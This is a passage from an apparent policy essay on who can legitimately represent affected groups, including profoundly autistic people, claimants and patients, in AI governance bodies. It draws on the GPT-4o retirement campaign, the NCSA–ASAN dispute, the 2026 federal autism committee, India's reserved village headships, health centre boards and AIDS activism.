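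The survey's organisers advertised it under the campaign's hashtag and on a forum for complaints about ChatGPT, so people who had gained little from GPT-4o were unlikely to answer. The results give OpenAI a reason to find out how the change affected disabled customers. They do not make the campaign an organisation of disabled people, which would require disabled people to lead it and to be a clear majority of its members.

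Above all, the campaigners lacked power over the company. Posts peaked around the February retirement, which went ahead, whereas the smaller protest in August had succeeded. Supporters sent a report, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, to OpenAI and to the justice departments of California and Delaware. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others who made their own substitutes. This gave them a partial exit that benefit claimants lack, since claimants cannot build a substitute for the benefits office.

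Similar protests have followed. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the model's fans consider its replacement inferior. The campaign *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) opposes the December retirement of a voice feature, partly because some customers depend on it for accessibility.

Each campaign defends a different product, and people who love one model may dislike another. Still, users seem to share an interest in fair notice, a real choice and an explanation when a company withdraws something they rely on. Paying users might therefore be a constituency on how companies retire products, but not on how a chatbot should talk.

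### Testing a particular group

Whether a group is a constituency depends on the decision as well as the people, so an AI body could begin by asking a random sample of the group about an actual proposal. A sample of volunteers would not be adequate, for the reasons the GPT-4o surveys illustrate.

Suppose an agency surveys 1,000 people drawn from its list of claimants and finds that 90% want written reasons for every decision, while 52% would choose a fully automated decision in a day over a human one in six weeks. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the claimants clearly agree about reasons and are split about speed. An organisation could represent them on the first question. On the second, the agency should check whether the split reflects a difference between claimants, such as having simple or complicated cases. If it does, there may be two constituencies. The agency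 would also need to look separately for small groups whose problems don't show up in the totals.

Other evidence would show whether people can leave. Researchers could follow subscribers who switch to a rival after an unwelcome change and measure how much time, money and saved work they lose. For claimants, it would be enough to find out what happens to their income if they refuse the automated system.

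It is fairly easy to check who chose the spokespeople, how many people had a vote and whether the members have ever replaced one. Another useful check is to ask the spokespeople to predict the survey results before anyone sees them. If officials who have never met a claimant predict the answers better, the spokespeople are not in close touch with the people they speak for.

The hardest question to answer is whether a group that fails these tests could pass them later. Someone would have to fund organisers, meetings and advisers in a few places but not in similar ones, then repeat the survey after several years. If claimants in the funded places had begun to choose spokespeople and agree on demands, they would have lacked only organisation. If they were still as divided as before, a method suited to a mixed public would probably serve them better than a reserved seat.

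## Who speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves

Some people will never be able to choose a spokesperson, however much anyone spends on organisers and meetings. A man with a profound intellectual disability may use no words and understand only a few. If a committee is writing rules for the monitoring systems in his group home, somebody else has to tell the committee how those systems affect him. His parents may think this is plainly their job, but many disabled activists think the job belongs to disabled activists, or that he can express more than his parents suppose.

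The argument is fiercest over autism, because one diagnosis covers both married graduates and adults who need someone with them day and night.

### The parents' case

The National Council on Severe Autism (NCSA) started in the United States in January 2019 to add what it called a strong voice "for those who cannot speak for themselves". Its president, Jill Escher, said in *New group faces backlash over its goals for severe autism* (Opar, 2019) that her two teenagers had the abilities of preschoolers and relied on her to brush every tooth. Amy Lutz, its secretary, described adults who wear helmets and arm braces to stop them from hitting themselves in the face hundreds of times an hour. She said NCSA supported self-advocates but did not represent them.

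Gaudio (2025), an NCSA fellow with an autistic sibling, argues against "nothing about us without us" in *10 Disability Slogans and Legal Terms* on the grounds that it includes only people who can sit at a table and represent their own interests. She writes that people with severe autism cannot do this, so requiring them to represent themselves leaves them "without any representation at all". She concludes that parents, caregivers and guardians must represent them, and that excluding these representatives produces policy for people with milder disabilities.

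NCSA also told the main federal autism committee that nearly 30% of autistic children had profound autism, and asked it to spend 30% of each meeting on these children and another 30% on intellectual disability (Kancir, 2023, *NCSA Public Comment to the IACC*).

The complaint about neglect has some support. Opar reports that studies including severely affected people became much rarer over 25 years, even as autism diagnoses rose. Researchers choose whom to study, so self-advocates are not obviously to blame. The decline suggests that people who cannot complain are easy to leave out, but it does not show that their parents are the right people to complain for them.

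### The self-advocates' answer

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), which is run by autistic people, holds that nobody is "too disabled" to be a self-advocate. ASAN's *Our Motto* counts refusing something, in words or actions, as self-advocacy. In *Profound Concerns about “Profound Autism”*, Kapp (2023) reviewed research on autistic people who speak little and found that they can communicate, especially with a responsive partner, but that other people can also frustrate their communication.

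ASAN's critics can fairly reply that when a woman pushes a tablet away, a committee can't tell from this how long the tablet's maker may store her data. Her carers can learn something about the tablet from her refusal, and it should count in her own care, but someone would still have to turn it, and the refusals of many other people, into a rule.

Self-advocates also argue that parents have interests of their own. Shannon Des Roches Rosa told Opar that NCSA was on "the parents' side" and not the children's. But some critics are parents themselves, so the dispute does not simply set parents against disabled people. Rosa has an autistic son who needs a lot of support, and she thinks most of her family's problems came from not understanding him. Carol Greenburg, another critic, is autistic and has an autistic son who speaks a little. She planned to look for a home that he would choose.

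Parents and their autistic adult children can have different interests in housing. NCSA supported federal funding of gated communities for severely autistic adults. An ageing mother has good reason to want a secure place that will take her son after she dies, but this is no evidence that he would choose to live there. Rosa feared that residents would lose control over things such as what they ate and when they socialised, and that abuse would go unnoticed.

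The two organisations also differ on surveillance. NCSA (2026) says it has endorsed cameras and other technology, where people need them, since 2018. ASAN opposes cameras in classrooms for disabled children because other children would not accept being watched all day, even though some of the disabled children cannot report that a teacher is hurting them. It would rather have disabled and non-disabled children taught together so that classmates can speak up about abuse, which would make those classmates proxies too.

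Much of the dispute is now about the label "profound autism", which a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed in 2021 for autistic people who need access to an adult around the clock. *Defining Profound Autism* (Pitney, 2026) reports on researchers' attempt to agree on a definition. In September, ASAN (2026) published a toolkit opposing the label and comparing it to older terms such as "low-functioning".

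The label affects who counts as a proxy. If autistic people are one community, as ASAN maintains, an autistic lawyer who speaks about group homes belongs to the group she speaks for. If people with profound autism are a separate group, she is as much an outsider as their parents are. Some parents define the group so that no autistic critic could belong to it. Pitney quotes a father, James Terminello, who wrote that people articulate enough to dispute such research are not autistic "on a scale that I care to recognize".

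### Supported decision-making and its limits

NCSA supports guardianship, in which a court gives someone else the power to decide. ASAN's alternative is supported decision-making, in which the disabled person keeps that power and chooses trusted people to help. Suppose a man with an intellectual disability has to choose between two flats. His supporters might take him to both, show him photographs afterwards, explain the rent with real money, and help him tell the landlord his answer. They can advise him against the flat he likes, but they cannot overrule him.

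The method is harder to apply when nobody can tell what the person wants. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), on legal capacity, the CRPD Committee wrote that if serious efforts to discover someone's wishes fail, others should act on the "best interpretation" of that person's will and preferences, not on their best interests. For example, a woman who does not speak might cry every time the bus arrives to take her to a day centre. A guardian applying the best-interests standard could keep sending her because the activities are good for her. Under the best-interpretation standard, her crying bears directly on the decision because it is evidence of whether she wants to go. Someone still has to interpret the crying, however, and may misread it.

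Someone helping a person communicate can also end up speaking for them without anybody noticing. In facilitated communication, which became popular in the early 1990s, a helper steadied the hand or arm of a disabled person who was typing. When researchers showed the helper and the typist different pictures, the typed answers named what the helper had seen. Many helpers had sincerely believed that the words were not theirs. This problem does not arise when someone types unaided, but it might when a communication device uses AI to complete their sentences.

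General Comment No. 7 gives families a limited role, though it otherwise ranks organisations *for* disabled people below those that disabled people control. Under paragraph 12(d), public bodies should include family organisations in consultation and decision-making when people with intellectual disabilities, people with dementia or disabled children want their families' support. The CRPD Committee expects relatives to help their disabled family members "have a voice and take full control of their own lives", and to promote supported decision-making. NCSA would have difficulty promoting supported decision-making while it defends guardianship.

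The paragraph also leaves unclear whether a parents' organisation qualifies when the disabled person cannot express a wish for their family's support. The Committee avoided this question by asserting in paragraph 16 that all disabled people can take part "effectively and fully".

### Does a political voice require independence?

Some of the difficulty may come from the idea that a self-advocate knows their own interests and states them unaided. Clifford (2013), in *A Narrative Inquiry of Self Advocacy*, calls this ideal "sovereignty", meaning control over one's life, body and future. She argues that it assumes a level of cognitive ability that some people do not have, and so excludes them from a movement that exists for them.

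Clifford observed a self-advocacy organisation in the southern United States between 2008 and 2010. At one chapter's monthly meeting in a restaurant, the members had little independent control. An adviser pointed to each line of the agenda and told the chairman what to say. A supervisor whispered the treasurer's report to an attendant, who whispered it to the treasurer. The treasurer then called out "Fifty one dollars!"

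Clifford takes a different measure from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who understood politics as unpredictable action in public among other people. By that measure, it mattered that members met where other diners could see them. Of about twenty local chapters, only this one met in public. The others met in the homes and workshops where agencies housed or employed their members, partly because the agencies would not take them anywhere else.

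This is a good reason to have people with profound disabilities present when a committee discusses their homes. Engineers might design a monitoring system differently after spending a day with the man who will live under it. But they would not learn everything they need to know from being with him, and the chapter meeting shows how easily a helper can end up in charge. Clifford's argument gives us reason to respect dependence, but people with profound disabilities may still need proxies.

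### Seats for disabled people and relatives in American law

Each American state has a developmental disabilities council, which uses federal money to plan and promote better services. The Developmental Disabilities Assistance and Bill of Rights Act of 2000 requires at least 60% of each council's members to be people with developmental disabilities or certain relatives or guardians. A third of this group must be people with developmental disabilities, a third must be relatives or guardians, and the rest can be any mix of the two.

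On a council of 30, at least 18 seats would go to the two groups together. If the council reserved exactly 18, each group would have between 6 and 12 seats, or 20% to 40% of the council. An organisation with that membership would not qualify as an organisation of disabled people under General Comment No. 7, which requires a clear majority of members to be disabled.

Congress limited eligible relatives to parents or guardians of children, and close relatives or guardians of adults with mental impairments who "cannot advocate for themselves". People who work for a state agency that receives money under the Act, or manage another body that does, cannot take any of these seats. But governors appoint the members, and the Act contains no procedure for deciding whether an adult can advocate for themselves.

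The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee (IACC), which advises the federal government on autism, reserves far fewer seats for disabled people. According to ASAN (2026), the law requires at least three autistic members, three parents or guardians, and three representatives of leading autism organisations. Public members must make up more than a third of the committee but less than half, and government officials fill the other seats. Aboulenein (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Kennedy names new chair for US autism advisory panel* that the committee had 21 federal and 20 public members in September 2026. Three autistic members would be about 7% of that total.

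### The autism committee in 2026

In January 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced all the public members of the federal autism panel. Disability Scoop's *RFK Jr. Overhauls Federal Autism Panel* (2026) reports that the number of self-advocates fell from seven to three, the legal minimum. The biographies of eleven of the 21 people listed by Kennedy's department, HHS, describe them as parents of autistic children.

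The three autistic appointees were not the kind of articulate self-advocates NCSA had complained about. Caden Larson is a non-speaking mathematics student. Elizabeth Bonker types to communicate and runs a charity that teaches other non-speaking people to do the same. Daniel Keely, who was still in high school, was diagnosed with severe intellectual disability at three and first spoke in second grade. Many people would once have assumed that all three needed someone else to speak for them.

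The Autism Society (2026) welcomed the places for non-speaking people and parents, though with reservations. ASAN called the committee "illegitimate" and said Kennedy had appointed none of the many qualified people, autistic and non-autistic, whom autism organisations had nominated. Sam Crane, a self-advocate who had served two terms, called the change a major step backwards. Other critics objected mainly to the science of the new members, several of whom had promoted a link between vaccines and autism. AJMC's *Autism Research Leaders Launch Independent Committee to Counter RFK’s Panel* (2026) reports that researchers had formed a rival committee by March.

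At its first public meeting, on 28 April, the new committee recommended that the government adopt the term "profound autism". ASAN (2026) complained that the proposals had appeared only the previous Friday evening, after the deadline for comments, and accused the health department of making "policy about us without us".

Disability Scoop's *Government Panel Recommends Adopting ‘Profound Autism’ Label* (2026) reports that the committee's definition does not require a diagnosis of intellectual disability, partly because tests for it can underestimate people, and that some supporters of the label, including Escher, hesitated over the move. The Transmitter's *Slightly unhinged federal autism meeting portends unclear research priorities* suggests that the definition may reflect committee members' interest in facilitated communication.

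The committee approved a strategic plan in late August. NCSA (2026) supported much of the draft but objected to its rejection of scientific consensus and to how the committee had produced it. *While the IACC Strategic Plan Passed, Our Community Remains Deeply Concerned* (Allred, 2026), a joint statement from a broad group of organisations, reports that members received the last 4,100 pages of public comments, nearly half the total, the day before the meeting, and that several relied on AI summaries. It also reports that staff had analysed only recurring themes because they lacked the resources and people to deal fully with so many comments. A problem that affected one non-speaking person in a thousand would probably not have recurred often enough to appear in their analysis.

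In September Kennedy replaced the chair, Sylvia Fogel, who has an autistic child, with a federal official. Fogel remained a member.

NCSA and ASAN disagree about who should represent severely autistic people, but both objected to how this committee worked. The law guaranteed seats to autistic people and to parents but let a politician choose who filled them. That fails the sixth test drawn from General Comment No. 7, which requires organisations to pick their own members.

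### Children, people with dementia and people who do not know

AI governance bodies will face the same question about people with no connection to autism. People whom an AI system scores without their knowledge can usually speak for themselves once they know about it, so the best remedy is to tell them. Until an agency does, somebody else may have to act for them. Dutch civil rights groups and a trade union federation took the government to court over SyRI, a system that combined public records to flag possible benefit fraud. The government did not routinely tell people that the system had flagged them. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

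Those groups could reasonably act as proxies because they asked for openness and an end to secret scoring, which almost anyone in that position would want. They would have had a much weaker claim to say how strict a lawful system should be. If an agency argues that telling everyone about the scoring would help fraudsters, an oversight body could tell a random sample of the people scored and ask for their views.

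Parents are the obvious proxies for young children, and good ones for many decisions. A mother will notice that a talking toy frightens her three-year-old, but she may be slower to object to one that keeps him quiet for hours. She is an unsuitable proxy for him on a system that scores families for the risk of child neglect, because the system assesses her. A children's commissioner, together with young adults whose families such a system had scored, would be better placed to represent him. The CRPD Committee suggests inviting disabled children to meetings or asking them for essays, which could work for a ten-year-old but not for a three-year-old.

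A person with dementia may have left evidence of what they wanted. People in the earlier stages can also organise and speak about what may lie ahead, as they do in Dementia Alliance International, whose members all have a diagnosis. But earlier and later wishes can conflict. Suppose a woman writes soon after her diagnosis that she will accept any technology that keeps her safe. Three years later, her care home installs an AI camera to detect falls, and every night she hangs a towel over it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes a person formed while competent should normally prevail. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the person who exists now to the one who wrote the instructions.

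Her daughter may want the camera because she worries about falls, and the home may want it so that it can employ fewer night staff, but neither has to live on camera. The home could try a floor sensor and see whether the resident leaves it alone before anyone chooses between the letter and the towel.

### When a proxy might be acceptable

These cases suggest some conditions for letting a proxy speak to an AI body, each with a sign that the arrangement is going wrong.

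| Condition | Sign that the proxy is failing |
|---|---|
| The people concerned have first had information, time and help to communicate | Some of them answer the question once somebody offers pictures, a device or a trial |
| The proxy speaks only for those who still cannot answer, and only on named questions | The proxy uses their needs to settle matters for people who can answer |
| The proxy declares any personal interest and argues for it separately | The advice regularly makes the proxy's own life easier or cheaper |
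| The advice rests on what the people concerned have said or done | The proxy cannot name a time when their behaviour changed the advice |
| Somebody independent can challenge or replace the proxy | Others who know the same people well keep giving a different account |

Parents usually have their own interest in the outcome, but it would be foolish to exclude them for that reason. If his daughter's night monitor wakes a father five times, it affects him too. A committee could give him a seat as a carer and separately ask what he has seen his daughter do when the alarm sounds. It should also ask her care workers what they have seen her do, without letting them confer. State developmental disabilities councils do not separate these roles, so a relative on a council can speak for their own interests and the disabled person's at once.

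Even well-meaning people who know a patient well can misjudge what the patient would want. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and asked their chosen or next-of-kin representatives to guess the answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time. Patients who cannot answer at all may be harder to predict, and nobody can check those guesses against the patient's own answers.

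A standards body could check some guesses by observation. For example, it could ask relatives, care workers and the manufacturer to predict which of two monitoring systems a group of non-speaking residents would tolerate better, then try each system for a month and record the residents' sleep, distress and attempts to remove the equipment. If the relatives predicted no better than the manufacturer, the relatives would have little claim to special knowledge on that point.

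Other decisions do not affect how residents behave. No resident will sleep worse because a company keeps the video for a year instead of a week. On such questions a parent has no behaviour to interpret and is giving a personal opinion. The committee might do better to ask disabled people who live under similar monitoring and can answer, and to give residents who cannot answer at least as much protection as those people demand for themselves.

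## Whether reserved seats change decisions

A committee can include affected people and still make the same decisions it would have made without them. The early councils in British day centres had seats for the people who attended but gave them little power. Village councils, clinics and courts elsewhere have tried stronger arrangements, and some kept good enough records to show what effect the seats had.

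### How a seat can leave power where it was

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight ways officials involve citizens, according to how much power each gives the citizens. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, and most of her examples come from Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods.

| Rung | What happens |
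|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run a programme and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular programme |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise or hold a few seats, and officials decide |
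| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents what will happen |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' complaints as faults in the residents |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a rubber-stamp committee as proof of public support |

Arnstein did not count the bottom two rungs of her ladder as participation, and she called the next three tokenism. A reserved seat can be placation or partnership, depending on what comes with it. If its holder answers to no organised group and the old elite keeps a majority, the elite can outvote the holder.

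This can happen even when the neighbourhood elects its representatives. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents who were attending three to five meetings a week spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for toddlers. The neighbourhood was half Black and half white, and the city proposed two playgrounds for the Black half and four for the white half. When Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot. Most of the residents did not understand it, and they approved the plan.

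Philadelphia's residents did better, with 5 of the 11 seats on the policy committee, and the city could not send a plan to its council until it had settled any differences with their organisation. The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers and for its leaders to receive $7 a meeting. In New Haven, a residents' corporation had 11 of 21 seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant.

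Such arrangements were rare. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities shared much power, and in all but one of those the residents had forced the city to negotiate. This makes the cases hard to interpret, because residents who were organised enough to win seats might have got their way without the seats. Arnstein also describes a case in which consultation alone changed the decision. Planners in Denver thought residents needed consumer education because local shops were overcharging them. The residents explained that the shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

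Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which talk of involvement hides that people have little power or are working unpaid. They distinguish three kinds of participation. Participation as work includes tasks such as labelling photographs for an AI system's training data. Participation as consultation takes place in short projects that end when the designers have what they need. Participation as justice involves long partnerships that benefit both sides. Suresh and colleagues, who compare this scheme with Arnstein's ladder, say that in the last kind, communities help decide whether the system should be built at all.

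Compulsory participation can make the problem worse. Sloane and colleagues observe that when cities required workshops before approving a building project, the workshops could become a performance, with experts ignoring what people recommended. General Comment No. 7 would make consultation compulsory on a much larger scale, so it carries the same risk. Sloane and colleagues argue from examples and don't estimate how common participation-washing is, but they propose a public database of failed participation projects, which would help fill that gap.

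A reserved seat may also change decisions to benefit the wrong people. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. A journalist once offered to give him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had, they would probably never have been on the phone together.

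The same selection applies to an AI committee. A blind lawyer probably joins one because of her degree and good job, which also keep her away from the benefits office whose scoring system the committee is discussing. Táíwò accepts that she may know more than anyone else present. He objects to treating her interests as those of the group she represents, and to failing to examine the process that let her in and kept others out.

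He would rather build new institutions than redistribute speaking time in existing ones. When residents of Flint, Michigan, complained in 2014 about discoloured, foul-smelling tap water, the state's environment department, which had fifty scientists, insisted that it was safe. Residents worked with outside scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and exposed the lead in the water. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to the new water source was Black, but this had not protected Flint's many Black residents.

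### Village councils in India

The best evidence that a reserved post can change decisions comes from India, where a constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council headships for women. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) could treat this as an experiment because officials chose the councils mechanically, listing them by an old serial number and reserving every third headship. Women led all the reserved councils and very few of the others, and the two sets of villages had been alike before the reservation.

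A council serves about 10,000 people in several villages and spends state money on things like wells and roads. Chattopadhyay and Duflo surveyed 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 hamlets in a poorer district of Rajasthan. They recorded women's and men's requests to the council to find out what each group wanted. Drinking water, which women fetch, made up 31% of women's requests for public works in West Bengal and 17% of men's. Women there also asked for roads somewhat more often than men, because road building gave them paid work. In Rajasthan, men cared more about roads because they travelled to find jobs.

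| Average per village | Headship reserved for a woman | Headship not reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Water facilities built or repaired, West Bengal | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Water facilities built or repaired, Rajasthan | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Roads in good condition, West Bengal | 41% | 23% |
| Roads in good condition, Rajasthan | 90% | 98% |

Water investment was more than 50% higher under the reserved headships in both places. The result for roads is more convincing, because roads improved where women wanted them and got slightly worse where men did. Contrary to one prediction, reservation made no clear difference to irrigation in West Bengal, even though men there asked for it far more often than women.

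West Bengal had already tried reserving ordinary council seats. After the 1993 election women held 36% of them, but they headed only 196 of 3,324 councils, and people judged the policy a disappointment. Although the council decides by majority vote and the head has no veto, the head is the only member who works full time, and villagers bring their requests to the head's office.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo describe the head's influence with a simple formula. Put every possible policy on a scale from 0, the most favourable to women, to 1, the most favourable to men. The council carries out

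x = αw + (1 − α)μ,

where w is the policy the head wants, μ is the policy the local elite wants, and α is the head's share of the power. Suppose the elite wants 0.9 and the typical voter 0.5. With α at one half, a woman who wants 0.2 delivers 0.55 and a man who wants 0.6 delivers 0.75. The woman's own view is further from the typical voter's than the man's is, but her result is closer, because she and the elite pull in opposite directions. If α falls to 0.1, she delivers 0.83 and he delivers 0.87, so it hardly matters who holds the post.

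The model also implies that women may not run for posts with little power. Running for office is a burden, and it was heavier for women in these villages because many families disapproved of a woman campaigning. If the burden outweighs what she could change by winning, no woman runs, and the elite gets its way completely. An AI committee that offers an unpaid seat with little influence might likewise struggle to fill it.

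Women council heads were no more responsive than men to the particular complaints of women in a given village. They seem to have built wells because they shared other women's priorities rather than because they listened more closely. This supports descriptive representation, though the case would be weaker for a minority whose members want very different things from one another. In West Bengal, at least, women were also about twice as likely to bring a request to the council when a woman led it.

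### Patient majorities at American health centres

American community health centres treat patients whether or not they can pay, and federal law requires at least 51% of each centre's board members to be its patients. A board has between 9 and 25 members. HRSA, the federal agency that funds the centres, bars employees and their close relatives from membership. It also allows at most half of the non-patient members to earn more than a tenth of their income from health care. These rules address some of the conflicts of interest that worried Arnstein, but they do not prevent the selection that Táíwò describes.

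*Who governs federally qualified health centers?* (Wright, 2013) used four years of federal data to divide board members into non-patients, patients who resembled the centre's typical patient, and patients who did not. Typical patients were a minority of board members. Interviews with thirty members confirmed wide social and economic gaps between the patients on the boards and the centres' other patients. Any patient counts equally towards the 51%, whether she is an uninsured cleaner or a lawyer who has her flu jab at the centre.

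Wright (2015), in *Do patients have a voice?*, found that typical patients were significantly less likely than other members to chair the board or sit on its executive committee, which has much of the power to set the agenda. He explains that small groups tend to reproduce the social ranking around them, so people with more prestigious jobs get the leadership positions.

Health centres decide how many kinds of non-medical help to offer, such as help getting to care, and insurers do not usually pay for these. In *Consumer governance and the provision of enabling services*, Wright (2012) found that the share of patients on the board made no difference to the range offered. Centres with more typical patients on the executive committee offered a wider range, though not a larger amount. He called the effect small.

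Wright and Ricketts (2013), in *When patients govern*, found that the amount of free and subsidised treatment a health centre provided depended on how many of its patients were uninsured and hardly at all on who governed it. Interviews in Wright and Martin's *Mission, Margin, and the Role of Consumer Governance in Decision-Making* suggested that executive directors and staff had more influence than boards. Respondents valued patient board members for knowing what the community needed but criticised them for lacking professional skills and objectivity.

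These studies don't show that patient majorities are useless. Every board had to be at least 51% patients, so the studies could compare a board that was 55% patients with one that was 75%, but could not compare either with an ordinary hospital board. Having a patient majority at all may have changed decisions a good deal. Members also weren't assigned to executive committees at random, and a centre that already cared about poor patients may have been more willing to promote them.

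### AIDS activists and drug trials

An AI standards committee's work is more technical than a village council's. The closest precedent for outsiders changing technical decisions is probably the campaign by American AIDS activists in the late 1980s, which the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in full in *Impure Science* (1996).

People with AIDS had few treatments and joined trials to get new ones. Researchers gave some participants a placebo and often barred everyone from taking other medicines, including drugs that prevented a deadly pneumonia. Some participants cheated by having their pills analysed and dropping out if they had the placebo, and others pooled their pills so that everyone got at least a partial dose. A trial cannot show whether a drug works if half the placebo group is secretly taking it.

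Activists could therefore argue, beyond appealing to compassion, that a trial acceptable to patients would produce better data. Members of ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, taught themselves virology and statistics, and some could eventually criticise a protocol line by line. They argued for letting participants take other necessary medicines, admitting a wider range of patients, and giving promising drugs to people who could not join a trial. Several statisticians agreed with them. In 1989 the government made the drug ddI available to people who could not join its trials.

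AIDS activists got seats after showing they could cause disruption. Protesters besieged the Food and Drug Administration in October 1988 and the National Institutes of Health in May 1990. The government's main network for AIDS trials then opened its meetings, created a body of community representatives and gave those representatives votes on its committees.

The seats came at the same time as protest, expertise and the researchers' need for cooperative patients, so nobody can say how much the seats contributed. Researchers could not run a trial without the activists, which gave them leverage that few affected people have over AI. A job applicant, for example, cannot disrupt an employer's ranking system by refusing to take part.

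The campaign's best-known treatment activists were mostly white, well-educated gay men, and women and people of colour complained that the trials still neglected them. As the experts among the activists grew closer to the scientists, they became more distant from other members, and some left ACT UP in 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group. In 1994 that group asked regulators to require a larger trial before approving a new drug, saquinavir. Other activists, who had fought for years to get drugs approved sooner, were furious. The Treatment Action Group may well have been right, since an early approval can leave patients not knowing whether a drug helps them. But activists were by then divided, so a government committee could not treat one activist's view as the patients' view.

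### Disabled people in the government of services

Disability services have put disabled people on boards and advisory groups for decades, yet there is surprisingly little research on the results. Researchers know more about what goes wrong than about the benefits. In Australia, where large providers increasingly have disabled board members, Hough (2022) found only anecdotes to support the claim that these members make services better or safer.

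The clearest case is the design of Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which gives disabled people individual budgets for support. A senior official later recalled that articulate wheelchair users had been over-represented in the planning, while a mother who also ran a service had been a "sole voice" for people with intellectual disabilities. The scheme was designed for confident consumers and began without supported decision-making or independent advocacy, although many people with intellectual disabilities needed both to spend a budget at all. Including more of them in the planning might have prevented this, but the government could also have heard them and still decided to save the money.

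A group for people with intellectual disabilities now advises a council, which advises the board of the agency that runs the scheme, so the group's members are two steps from any decision. At the New South Wales Council for Intellectual Disability, by contrast, the chair and most board members have intellectual disabilities. The organisation campaigns on only a few issues at a time so that they can go through each one slowly enough to lead the work.

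Support often fails for mundane reasons. In a British survey by Batty and colleagues (2022), people with learning disabilities who sat on advisory and research groups said that supporters did not turn up or left halfway through, and that papers never came in Easy Read. Self-advocates from Reinforce, a Melbourne group founded in 1981, won places on government committees but understood little of the meetings because of the jargon. By Arnstein's measure this was placation, even though the officials who invited them were often enthusiastic.

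### Laws that Mexico's Supreme Court annulled

Mexico's Supreme Court has annulled whole laws because legislatures had not consulted disabled people as the Convention requires. In August 2019 it annulled the state of Morelos's law on care for people with Down syndrome, and in April 2020 it annulled a 2018 Mexico City law on the same subject. The Court said that consultation must come before the decision, be open, accessible and informed, give disabled people priority over others, and have a real chance of affecting the result.

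Disabled people's organisations could not bring a case of this kind themselves, so they depended on a public body with lawyers, a budget and an interest in the subject. The national and Mexico City human rights commissions brought the case against the capital's law. Challengers had only thirty days after a law's publication to file, and the Court could strike the law down only if eight of its eleven judges agreed.

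Annulling the Mexico City law also did harm, because the law was meant to help people with Down syndrome. It set out duties on their health care, education and work, and those duties ended when the Court annulled it over a fault in how the legislature had made it. The Court limited the harm in a larger case. When it struck down the chapters on Indigenous and inclusive education in the national education law in June 2021, it delayed the effect for eighteen months so that Congress could consult people and pass a replacement. Families could still lose their protection if Congress missed the deadline.

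The Court had reason not to spare laws that benefited disabled people, because a court cannot easily tell which laws do so without asking the people affected. Mexico's autism law of 2015 provided for certificates stating that an autistic person was fit to work, presumably to reassure employers. No other worker needed one, and in 2016 the Court struck the certificates down as discriminatory. An exemption for helpful laws would also risk repeating the mistake of parents and professionals who were sure they knew what helped.

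A more serious worry is that annulment can penalize a legislature that passes a disability law but not one that passes none. Delayed annulment still seems the best available remedy, perhaps with a rule that existing entitlements continue until the replacement law takes effect. Whether consultation then changes the law is a separate question, which someone could answer by comparing each annulled law with its replacement and asking the people consulted which changes came from them.

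### Seats, agendas, money, training and remedies

The number of seats matters less than campaigners tend to assume. In West Bengal, women held 36% of ordinary council seats but few headships, and adding patients to a health centre's board had no measurable effect. One reason is that a few members can often decide a vote when the rest of the committee is divided, but almost never when a majority votes together. Suppose two affected people sit on a committee of 21 and always vote the same way. If each of the other 19 votes as if by coin toss, the pair decides the result about 35% of the time. If 11 of the 19 work for companies with a common position and vote for it, they already have a majority, so the pair never decides the result.

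Control of the agenda has the best support, since it fits both the Indian experiment and the American data on executive committees. But the Indian experiment does not isolate its effect, because a village head also has a full-time post, regular contact with the public and some standing, any of which might explain the wells. For an AI body, the equivalent of a headship would be chairing a drafting group or writing its first draft. A right to put items on the agenda would be weaker but much easier to obtain.

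There is less evidence on money. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents could pay their leaders and could hire and fire their own technicians. That is plausible, since residents in Providence could have checked the official's figures if they had had their own planner. But none of these studies tested the idea by giving money to some groups and withholding it from similar ones. Arnstein's opponents also pointed out that residents who have control without enough money can end up blamed for a programme that could never have worked.

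How much training people need depends on the job. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found no sign that inexperience explained what women heads did, but a village head can tell without training that a well is too far away. Drug trials required more training, and AI standards are more like drug trials. Training an activist to argue about statistics makes her more useful to a committee but less like the people she represents. *Consumers or Citizens?* (Wright, 2016) describes this problem in English health care, where officials want ordinary patients who have an extraordinary ability to represent others. Replacing members every few years would limit the problem, but the new members would need training.

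An enforceable remedy can make a body start again, as it did in Mexico, but it can't make the body agree with the people affected. Philadelphia's residents had more power, because the city could not go ahead with a plan until it reached an agreement with them. That kind of veto suits a neighbourhood organisation with a known membership, but it would be hard to justify for two unelected members of an AI committee.

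These features probably work in combination. Without a seat on the executive committee, even a trained representative has to rely on being invited, and a seat does little for someone who cannot follow the papers. This is only an inference, because none of the studies varied two features separately.

### From wells and clinics to AI rules

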